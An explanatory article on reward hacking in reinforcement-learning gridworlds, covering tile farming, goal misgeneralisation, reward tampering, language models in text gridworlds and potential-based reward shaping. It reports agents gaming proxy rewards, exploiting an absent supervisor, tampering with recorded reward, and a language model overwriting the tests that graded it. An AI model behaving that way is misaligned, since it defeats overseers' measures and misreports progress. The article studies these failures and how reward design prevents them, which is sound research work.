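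Average time to completion leaves out episodes in which the agent never reaches the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in six steps in one episode out of ten, and farms in the other nine, has an average time of six steps. The experimenter should always report this average with the completion rate. Tests should also run with random exploration switched off, since an agent that acts at random one step in ten can miss the goal even if it has learned the way there.

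How the hidden score is defined can affect the results. Leike and colleagues describe the boat's hidden score as net clockwise motion, which would give 0 to a boat that stays where it is. In DeepMind's code, a step into a wall counts as −1, the same as an anticlockwise move. A boat that pushes against a wall for a whole episode therefore scores −100, while one that moves back and forth scores 0, although neither makes net progress. Recording the agent's full path lets the experimenter check such cases and calculate other measures later.

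Measuring farming takes many training runs, each with a different *seed*, the number that sets a program's random choices. If half the runs learn to finish and half learn to farm, the average true return is 5, which describes none of them, so it is better to report how many runs ended in each behaviour. Even if none of 20 runs farms, the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

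Discarding runs can distort this count. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 seeds for a million steps and dropped the worst-performing quarter because A2C was unstable. This makes sense for studying what a successful learner does. But in the tile grid with a 30-step limit, a run that finishes earns a proxy return of 11 and a run that farms earns 28, so dropping the runs with the lowest proxy return would remove those that had learned to finish and make farming look more common than it was. The boat race doesn't have this bias between laps and shuttling, because both earn the same reward.

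### Telling farming from other failures

An agent that stands on the tile until the timeout isn't necessarily farming. It might have trained on the correct reward but learned the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the platform game CoinRun, they trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. In an earlier post on the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) hoped that the examples would draw attention to goal misgeneralisation as CoastRunners had to faulty rewards.

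Another of their experiments looks much more like farming. The agent collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Like the farming agent, it kept pursuing a means to the goal after that had stopped being useful, but it had never been rewarded for collecting keys.

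An agent's score on its training reward distinguishes farming from goal misgeneralisation. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent that has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward it trained on. Farming also appears during training, while goal misgeneralisation appears when the environment changes. More training in the changed environment can correct the wrong goal, because pursuing it now loses reward. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. But more training on a reward that favours farming only makes an agent farm more reliably.

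The same confusion could arise in the tile grid. Suppose the tile is brightly coloured but gives no reward, and during training the goal is always directly below it. A neural network might learn to head for the colour. If the designer then moves the goal, the agent might step down from the tile, not find the goal, go back up and repeat. On video this would look like an agent farming an entry-only tile.

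A third possibility is *tampering*, in which the agent interferes with how the program records reward. Suppose a fault in the cell at (2,1) makes the program record the tile's reward at every step the agent spends there. The agent can reach this cell in one step and collect 30 by the timeout without visiting the tile. To detect this, the experimenter keeps a separate log of the agent's path and recalculates the reward from the written rules. For a farming agent, the recalculated total matches the recorded one. The table compares the cases with a 30-step limit and no discounting, and its first row uses the entry-only tile.

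| Cause | Steps on the tile | Recorded training reward | Training reward recalculated from the path | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Correct reward, wrong goal learned | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Never finding the tile or the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tomato garden falls between farming and tampering. If the written rule gives reward for tomatoes that look watered, the agent in the bucket is farming that rule. If the rule gives reward for watered tomatoes and the agent's view is just the instrument for counting them, the agent has tampered with the instrument. Leike and colleagues list the grid under reward gaming, along with the boat race, but they connect the tomato garden to the *delusion box*, a thought experiment about agents that can alter their own observations. They cite a proof by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that any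 reinforcement learning agent is vulnerable to the delusion box.

An agent may also fail because it never learned how to reach the goal. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues tested a way to distinguish this failure from pursuit of the wrong goal. They compared how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some cell, averaged over all possible cells, with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule with no goal. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was over 99.9 percent for an agent that went to the goal's old position, and about 7 percent for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. A farming agent would presumably also count as pursuing a goal, so this method can't separate farming from goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation soon becomes impractical in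 larger environments.

An agent that farms the tile because it never learned the value of the goal is harder to recognise, since it follows the same path as one that farms deliberately. Its proxy return reveals the failure, because under the 8-step limit it earns 6 and the calculated best is 11. The number of times the agent entered the goal during training helps to explain the failure. If that number is zero, the agent never received the goal's reward and could not have learned from it.

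In Leike and colleagues' "whisky and gold" grid, an agent can take an early reward that lowers its total. Reaching the gold gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, and drinking a flask of whisky on the way gives 5. After drinking, the agent acts at random 90 percent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky because its update values each state as though the agent will act perfectly from then on, which ignores how much the random steps lower the total. Rainbow learned to avoid the flask when it used Sarsa, an update based on the actions the agent really takes. Since the reward and the hidden score are identical in this grid, the mistake was in the learning and not in the reward.

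### What a grid controls and what it omits

In a small grid, the experimenter knows every state, can calculate the best policy exactly, and can change one rule while leaving the others alone. The experimenter can also run training hundreds of times, and so can tell a flaw in the reward from a flaw in the learner. Clark and Amodei could not easily have done this with the boat in CoastRunners, where nobody had calculated the best score.

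The true reward is the most artificial part. Leike and colleagues wrote each performance function for one particular grid and warn that it may not apply to other versions of the same problem. Booth and colleagues point out that their method also needs a true score, which is hard to specify in many real tasks. A designer who could write down the true reward for every state would often have less need for a proxy.

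Grids also leave out most of what makes real tasks difficult. The boat and the tile agent see their whole world, which never changes between episodes, so they don't have to recognise objects or cope with unfamiliar places. Loopholes that depend on physics, other agents or a long series of actions can't appear. Leike and colleagues regard such grids as minimal checks because they think an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complex one. They stress that these tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists.

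Even small grids can be hard for today's algorithms. Leike and colleagues had to do a lot of tuning before their agents maximised the visible reward, because random moves explore a grid inefficiently. An untuned agent might avoid the loophole only because it hasn't found it, so a good hidden score means little until the experimenter has checked that the agent also does well on the reward it was trained to maximise.

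## Why learners settle on the tile, and whether abler agents do so less

An agent that explores badly can miss the goal as easily as it can miss a loophole. If it then farms the tile even though finishing would earn more proxy reward, it is in a *learning trap*. Farming can also be the *optimum*, meaning that no other policy earns more proxy reward.

In the running example without a step limit, farming the tile is the optimal policy at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.8, reaching the goal is worth 6.4 and staying on the tile is worth only 5, but a learner can still get stuck farming.

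### How Q-learning gets stuck at γ = 0.8

Suppose a tabular Q-learner starts with a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.5. Episodes time out after 30 steps, and the learner bootstraps at timeouts, so the limit doesn't change the values. At first the agent moves at random, so it is more likely to find the tile than the more distant goal.

The agent's first stay on the tile raises the entry for "stay" to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.95. After 27 stays, enough to fill the rest of the episode, the entry is 4.7, close to its limit of 5. Over later episodes, this value spreads back towards the start. The entry for stepping onto the tile from (1,3) approaches 5, the entry for moving right from (1,2) approaches 4, and the figure at the start is 3.2.

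The value also spreads down the column towards the goal. At (2,4), the entry for going back up approaches 5. At (3,4), right beside the goal, the entry for going up approaches 4, while the entry for stepping into the goal is still 0 because the agent has never made that move. If a random move takes the agent off the tile, the highest entry in the next cell leads it straight back.

To reach the goal from the tile, the agent now needs three random downward moves in a row. With ε = 0.1 and five actions, each move has a probability of 0.02, so all three together have a probability of 1 in 125,000. The agent has about 25 chances per episode to start this sequence, so it reaches the goal this way about once in 5,000 episodes. Programmers usually reduce ε during training. If ε starts at 0.1 and falls by 1 percent per episode, the chance that the agent ever completes the sequence is about 0.7 percent,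 however long training lasts.

One visit to the goal is also not enough. It raises the entry for stepping into the goal from 0 to 5, but the tile is two cells further back, and "down" on the tile is still worth only 4. If the other entries have settled, the agent has to make the walk seven times before "down" overtakes "stay". The later walks are much more likely than the first, because the agent prefers the step into the goal after one success and the last two steps after four. From then on, only the step off the tile has to be random. At γ = 0.99, no number of visits would make the agent prefer to leave the tile.

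Deep learners get stuck in similar ways. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes games in which random play loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn to do nothing, for instance by never serving in Tennis. It recommends ending an episode after five minutes without reward. According to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the Atari paper also mentions agents in Bank Heist, Kangaroo and Elevator Action that loop on a suboptimal path to keep collecting a small reward. The five-minute rule would not interrupt such a loop, because the agent keeps receiving reward.

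### Language models in text grids

Q-learning starts out knowing nothing about grids, but a language model can read a map and guess what a goal looks like, so it might find the goal more easily. Çağatan and Zhao tested this with text versions of the nine AI Safety Gridworlds. They gave each model the grid as characters, the symbol for the agent, the four possible moves, and the model's last four observations and moves. The prompt did not describe the task, partly so that the models wouldn't recognise a published test and recall the right answer.

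They first ran four existing models without training them, in episodes of 50 steps. The table gives their average boat race scores and, for comparison, what perfect laps and a perfect two-cell loop would earn per episode.

| Behaviour | Hidden score | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.00 | −18.98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.66 | 9.43 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |
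| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.42 | 24.07 |
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 50 | 25 |
| Perfect loop (calculated) | 0 | 25 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost without error. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop, which ran from step 36 onwards in the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate. Its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation, but the model kept looping.

Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but the prompts they published contain no rewards, so the reward couldn't have been why GPT-5-mini looped. It also did poorly on the observed reward. A score of 9.43 means it entered an arrow cell in the right direction about 20 times, while an agent looping perfectly would have done so 25 times. Its hidden score was higher than its observed reward, and it made about one and a half laps per episode on average. The model's behavior seems to reflect uncertainty about what to do,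 which is different from getting a high proxy reward while doing badly on the true one.

The run with a stated goal supports this reading. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, both its scores rose by more than 25 points. They conclude that the missing task description isn't the main problem, because the Thinking model did far better than the Instruct model when neither had one. But the instruction closed more than half the gap in hidden score between the two models. Çağatan and Zhao didn't repeat the test with GPT-5-mini. Higher reasoning effort raised that model's hidden score to 21.2, while a larger token budget didn't help the Instruct model.

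The grid with the absent supervisor has the same difficulty. All four models preferred the short route through the punished cell, whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, compared with 32 and 17 for an agent that always takes the short route. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would take the long route only when the supervisor was present, and its observed reward would average 44.

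An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on a grid that tests whether an agent interferes with its own shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it walked into the shutdown cell because it mistook the cell for an item to collect.

### What training on the reward changed

In a second set of experiments, Çağatan and Zhao trained another model, Qwen2.5, at sizes of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a method that runs a group of episodes from the same start, in this case four, and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Here the reward did shape the behaviour, even though it didn't appear in the prompt.

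Before training, models of every size scored well below zero on both observed reward and hidden score in the boat race. After training, all of them had learned to step on and off one arrow. The 7B and 14B models reached an observed reward of about 22, which means about 24 arrow entries out of a possible 25, with a hidden score near 0. In the supervisor grid, two of the three 7B runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the third stalled. The 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

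The larger models had few runs. Çağatan and Zhao report three seeds for the 7B model in all four training grids, but three seeds for the 14B model only in Island Navigation and Distributional Shift. Because of cost, they stopped the 14B runs in the boat race and the supervisor grid after more than 100 training steps, before the results had fully settled.

They then tried several remedies, though not all of them in every grid.

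| Remedy | Where they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for single steps instead of whole episodes | Supervisor grid, Island Navigation | Same behaviour |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | Supervisor grid | Same behaviour, reached later |
| History of 10 steps instead of 2 | Supervisor grid | Same behaviour |
| Entropy bonus, an incentive to keep choices varied | All four grids | Same failures at a low setting, incoherent text at a high one |

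Distributional Shift needed no remedy because training already worked well there. In the boat race, the researchers tried only one remedy, an entropy bonus. They partly blame the loop on GRPO assigning credit to whole episodes, but they didn't test step-by-step credit in that grid.

### Did the models fail to explore?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute all the failures to the models being competent enough to go straight for the nearest reward, so that they settle on it before trying anything better. This explanation holds only if something better exists under the training reward. The next table compares the intended and learned behaviours on that reward.

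| Grid | Intended behaviour earns | Learned behaviour earns | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race, 50 steps | 25 | 25 if perfect | Tie |
| Supervisor grid | 41 | 44 if perfect | Optimum |
| Island Navigation | About 45 | A little below 0 | Trap |

In the boat race, the researchers describe laps as the globally optimal policy that the models never sampled, and their results table lists a maximum observed reward of about 50. They inferred that maximum from the original gridworlds paper, where Leike and colleagues used 100-step episodes. It is twice what either laps or looping can earn in 50 steps. If a GRPO group contained one episode of perfect laps and three of perfect looping, all four would earn the same total and training would favour none of them. Better exploration could therefore lead the model to complete laps, but the reward would not favour them over looping.

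The tie doesn't explain why models of every size chose the loop. One possible reason is that the loop is easier to carry out. It repeats the same two moves, while a lap requires the model to work out which of eight cells it is in. Each mistake that makes it miss an arrow entry reduces its reward by 3, so imperfect laps would earn less than a nearly perfect loop.

Agents can also learn the exploit without initial competence, as the A2C and Rainbow agents that Leike and colleagues trained from scratch learned to shuttle too. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes boat race agents with fewer than 16,000 parameters, trained with PPO. The paper uses the true score for training because a network trained only on the proxy reward discovers the exploit by itself.

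In the supervisor grid, the remedies failed, as one would expect if the model were at or near an optimum. The best policy for the observed reward takes the short route when the supervisor is absent and the long route otherwise, averaging 44 observed reward and 29 hidden reward. The 14B model came close, with 40 and 25. If it had tried the long route more often in unsupervised episodes, it would have learned only that this route earns 6 less. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) also points out that the exploit in this grid scores higher on the trained reward.

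The explanation does fit Island Navigation, where the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. Both the goal and the water end the episode, and the smaller models learned to head for the water. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, so ending the episode quickly in the water scores better than wandering for 50 steps, and GRPO reinforced that behavior. Reaching the goal would have scored far higher, but the models had almost no successful episodes to learn from, and step-by-step credit can't help without successes to credit. One 14B run found the goal and scored about 45, but the other 14B runs did not reliably do the same.

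### A reward that never favours farming

Metoyer studied traps more directly, using a reward under which abandoning the task can never be the best plan. The agents learned with PPO in two tasks from MiniGrid, a library of small grids. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to unlock a door and reach a ball.

Finishing earns the agent a reward of up to 1. The agent also earns reward for relieving three "needs", which are to see something new, pick something up and open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The *drive*, D, is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step, this second reward is the amount by which the drive falls.

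An agent can pick up the key, drop it, wait for the need to grow and earn reward by picking it up again. But as the need grows, the drive rises and the agent loses reward. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards cancel in pairs:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The drive can't go below zero, so the total can't exceed 0.75, and Metoyer proves that this limit also holds with discounting. On the entry-only tile, however, the agent loses no reward by stepping off, so the reward for stepping back on can grow without limit as the episode gets longer.

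An agent that doesn't finish can therefore earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer searched for ways to finish in 200 random layouts of each task and found one that earned at least 0.97 in every layout, even at the growth rate that made finishing least rewarding, so the best policy in all these layouts completes the task. Metoyer ran this check after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a 7×7 area.

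Many agents farmed anyway. In DoorKey, none of 20 farmed when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. They repeatedly picked up and dropped the key until time ran out. At the fastest rate tested, 1/20, the farming agents averaged a discounted total of −0.94, because relieving one need left the other two near their maximum. Finishing would have earned them more in every layout.

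Metoyer expected the agents to farm for the same reason as in the Q-learning trace, where farming took hold before the agent first found the goal. To test this, Metoyer started agents in the same room as the goal early in training. That should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 agents farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the change.

The algorithm's rescaling step made much more difference. PPO estimates how much better each action was than expected, and programs often rescale these estimates so that every batch has the same spread. At a growth rate of 1/40, 27 of 60 agents farmed with rescaling on, and none of 60 did with it off. Turning rescaling off did not prevent farming when farming earned more than finishing the task. When Metoyer replaced the capped reward with a fixed bonus for each event, all 20 agents farmed with rescaling off. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode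 and collected about 77 in bonuses, while finishing the task was worth at most 1. Metoyer doesn't recommend turning rescaling off, because without it, agents trained on the task reward alone never learned DoorKey.

In KeyCorridor, agents went through a phase of picking up the key again and again, typically peaking at 8 to 28 pickups per episode depending on the settings. Nearly all had stopped by the end of training, and every agent solved the task.

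Performance was worst when Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero, which is a form of tampering rather than farming. The best plan is to use this action once or twice and still finish the task. With the action, only 2 of 80 DoorKey runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 runs learned the task with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

These agents' choices stayed close to random. They pressed the reset button on 6 to 27 percent of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14 percent for purely random choice. That was still enough to collect over 90 percent of the 0.75 available. Half of the runs reached the goal within about 27,000 of their 2 million training steps, and only one of the 80 never reached it. But of the 77 runs that found the goal and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task.

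Failed exploration therefore doesn't fully explain these traps. Metoyer suggests that nearly random behaviour already collected almost all the reward from the needs, and that the goal's reward was too rare to stand out against it. Metoyer did not test this account, but the Q-learning trace shows a simple version of the problem, since the agent's first few visits to the goal don't change what it does on the tile. The agents could learn the task when resetting carried a penalty. All 20 runs learned it with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but only 3 did with a penalty of 0.01.

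The study covers two tasks and a single algorithm, mostly with one configuration. Metoyer published predictions along with the results, and 9 of the 23 failed, including the prediction that farming starts before the agent finds the goal.

### What greater ability changes

Whether abler agents farm the tile less depends on whether farming is a trap or an optimum. In the tile grid, it is a trap at γ = 0.8, so an agent that explores and learns better should leave the tile. At γ = 0.99 it is the optimum, so that agent should stay there more reliably. If two behaviours tie, as in the boat race, ability alone doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

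Pan and colleagues ran the best-known early study of this question, using the Atari game Riverraid and simulators of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained neural networks of different sizes on each, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size.

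One of the sudden changes came in the on-ramp problem that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. Smaller networks let the controlled cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones blocked the ramp. This matches the prediction for an optimum, because blocking the ramp always earned more proxy reward, but only the larger networks learned to do it.

Kinds of ability other than size also mattered. Giving cars finer control over their acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training with a proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

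Greater ability can also raise the true reward, as it did with another Riverraid proxy. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game score rose. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane safe at the start of the level.

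These networks were fairly small and trained from scratch, so the results are a poor guide to language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge. In a controlled coding testbed, a small language model also learned during training to overwrite the tests that graded it, which it had almost never tried before.

The different sizes of Qwen2.5 provide a weak test of the predictions. In the boat race, where laps and looping earn the same reward, all sizes from 1.5B to 14B learned the loop. In the supervisor grid, the 14B model came closer than the 7B model to the best policy for the observed reward. Its hidden score also rose, because it had learned to avoid the punished cell when the supervisor was present. In Island Navigation, a 14B run was the only one to escape the trap that caught the smaller models. All three results fit the predictions, but the last depends on one run out of three,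 and the 14B results in the other two grids come from unfinished training. The comparison between GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking provides little evidence about how ability affects farming, because neither model had a reward to maximise.

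## Reward designs that stop the tile from paying twice

When farming is the optimal policy, the designer has to change the reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap, it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost none while riding away.

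Klassen reduces the problem to a line of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives +2 in total and a step back gives −1. The agent can then step forward and back forever, gaining 1 per round trip. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, a round trip gives −2, the same as without the bonus.

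### Charging the agent for leaving

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule, potential-based shaping. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, a number that says how promising the state is, a move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the running example, let the tile have a potential of 1 and every other cell a potential of 0. The extra reward replaces the tile's old reward of 1 per step, and the reward for reaching the goal is still 10. At γ = 0.99, the agent gets 0.99 for entering the tile, loses 1 for leaving it, and loses 0.01 for each step it stays.

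An agent that steps onto the tile and straight off again receives a reward of 0.99, then a penalty of 1 one step later. Discounting reduces that penalty to 0.99, so the loop gains nothing. Waiting on the tile doesn't help, because the penalties of 0.01 for each step spent there exactly offset the benefit of delaying the exit penalty. If the agent never leaves, those small penalties have a discounted total of 0.99, which cancels the reward for entering.

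The same cancellation happens on every path. Over N steps, the discounted extra reward is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The extra rewards form a *telescoping sum*: the potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The agent can't change where it starts, so if the last state has a potential of 0, the extra reward has the same total whatever the agent does. From the start of the grid, the designer's route and a route that avoids the tile are both worth 9.5, and farming for ever is worth 0.

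Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal for the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal for the original one. Their proof subtracts the state's potential, Φ(s), from both sides of the equation that defines the best achievable values, which shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s). On the tile, counting only the goal's reward, stepping down is worth 9.8 and staying for one step first is worth 9.7. Shaping lowers these values to 8.8 and 8.7. Klassen notes that shaping lowers values by Φ(s) under any policy, not just the best one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

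Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one must know something about the environment to be sure the reward is safe. The once-only tile in the running example does not change the best policy.

The guarantee holds only if the γ in the formula is the one the learner uses. If the designer left it out, the agent would gain 1 by entering the tile, lose nothing by staying, and could keep the 1 by never leaving. With γ = 1, Ng and colleagues also assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state, whose potential must be 0. The tile grid without a timeout fails this condition because an agent can stay on the tile forever. The basic theorem also requires that the potential not change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats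 the guarantee as conditional in modern programs, which may reuse stored experience, rescale rewards and revise the potential as they learn.

### Episodes that end on the tile

The telescoping sum leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the state where the episode stops. If a 30-step timeout stops the agent on the tile, it never receives the penalty for leaving. With a tile potential of 1, it keeps 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, which does no harm because finishing is worth 9.5. But if a designer who wanted a stronger pull gave the tile a potential of 20, waiting there for the timeout would be worth 14.8. The agent would farm the tile again, this time for a single reward that no later penalty cancels. Waiting becomes worth more than finishing at a potential of about 12.9.

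Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, identified this leftover term as the reason shaping can change the best policy when episodes end. His example has two final states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a state with a potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no reward at any γ above about 0.1.

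His solution is to count the potential as 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit. The tile can keep its normal potential in every episode that continues past it. In the example with a potential of 20, the last step on the tile would then subtract 20 from the agent's reward, which cancels what it gained by arriving.

A timeout isn't a true termination, though, and the right treatment depends on whether the learner counts reward after it. If the learner bootstraps at timeouts, the designer should leave the last state's potential alone. Shaping lowers the value estimate for each state by that state's potential, so the lower estimate cancels the potential left over at the timeout. Setting the potential to 0 would in effect subtract it twice. If the learner treats the timeout as the end of all reward, no later estimate cancels the leftover potential, and the designer needs Grześ's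 rule, which sets it to 0.

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues point out that setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode also has a drawback (*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, 2023). If only the goal gives a reward, every episode that misses it has the same return, however close the agent came. They therefore keep the potential at the end of the episode and train two learners on the same experience. One chooses the actions and learns from the shaped reward, which may favour the wrong policy. The other learns from the original reward and produces the policy that is finally used. They prove that this second learner converges to the optimal policy, provided that its algorithm can learn from actions another policy chose, as Q-learning can.

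### Same optimum, different learning

The theorem does not cover how fast an agent learns. For tabular Q-learning, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose Q-table starts at the potential. Giving the tile a potential of 1 therefore has the same effect as starting its five entries at 1 instead of 0. This draws the agent to the tile early in training, and the effect can fade slowly. If the agent has not yet found the goal and staying looks best, each stay lowers the entry for staying by at most half a percent, at γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.5. At that rate, the entry takes at least 139 stays to halve.

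Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the agent's value table starts at the wrong values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25×25 grid, so that every best move earned 0 and every other move earned less. Agents whose tables started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose tables started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent that started at 1 had to try every action, perhaps several times, before the best one stood out. When the table started at −1, the first poor action the agent tried already looked better than the actions it hadn't tried.

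Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects in 160 training runs with PPO at γ = 0.99. Their agents had to cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the other. A line of wall (SimpleCrossing) or lava (LavaCrossing) blocked the way except for one opening, which moved between episodes. Lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only the 7×7 or 5×5 cells around it.

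They kept the potential at the 324-step time limit, so the guarantee was only approximate. A timeout could change an episode's total shaping by at most about 4 percent of the largest potential, because 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04. In the tile gridworld, where episodes time out after 30 steps, that bound would be about 74 percent.

They tried two potentials, based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the shortest path around the obstacles. They also tried a bonus for moving closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, like the first bicycle reward. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, from 0 to 1.

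| Training reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Progress bonus, free retreat | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.00 | Not tested |

None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus learned the task, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice. Repeating this loop earns up to about 2.0 in discounted reward, which is on the same scale as reaching the goal. Most runs learned the task with the straight-line potential, which used the same distances but subtracted reward when the agent retreated. This comparison is the clearest experimental evidence from a gridworld that penalising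 retreat matters.

The shortest-path potential helped with lava, where agents trained on the goal reward alone mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. The evidence for this improvement was stronger with the smaller view than with the larger one, where it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential, which directs agents across the lava as readily as through the gap, gave no clear benefit. With the wall and the smaller view, it slowed learning.

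Shaping also led more agents into the lava early on. Both potentials were negative except at final states, where they were 0, so entering any final state, including lava, earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Shaping adds up to the same total over an episode whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that is still close to random responds to the immediate reward. With the 7×7 view, 53 percent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29 percent under the shortest-path potential and 23 percent with no shaping. With a positive potential like the tile's, entering any final state, including the goal, gives a negative shaping reward.

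A few runs still got stuck in loops under a proper potential. With the wall and the 5×5 view, 3 of 10 shortest-path runs never learned. A negative potential gives a small reward at every step, even for turning on the spot, and without discounting these rewards add up. In the failed runs, the total reward was between 2.5 and 2.8 for timing out but only about 2.1 for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones, which turned the small reward into a small penalty. Two of 10 runs still failed, so the per-step reward can't be the whole cause, and they don't establish what else is involved. They used only one PPO configuration, which also rescaled the rewards, and ten runs per condition. Metoyer's agents had got stuck in a similar way, farming a key even though finishing was the best plan.

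### Paying once, charging for time and punishing timeouts

Simpler changes can also keep the agent from collecting the tile's reward twice. The next table compares them, without discounting, for an agent that has just reached the tile with 50 steps left. The agent has already collected the reward from the once-only tile, and Grześ's rule applies at the timeout for the tile with a potential.

| Design | Stay to the end | Finish at once | Stay 47 steps, then finish |
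|---|---|---|---|
| Original tile | 50 | 10 | 57 |
| Potential of 1 on the tile | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Once-only tile | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Original tile, step cost of 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Original tile, timeout penalty of 41 | 9 | 10 | 57 |

Where the last two columns tie, any discounting makes finishing at once the better plan.

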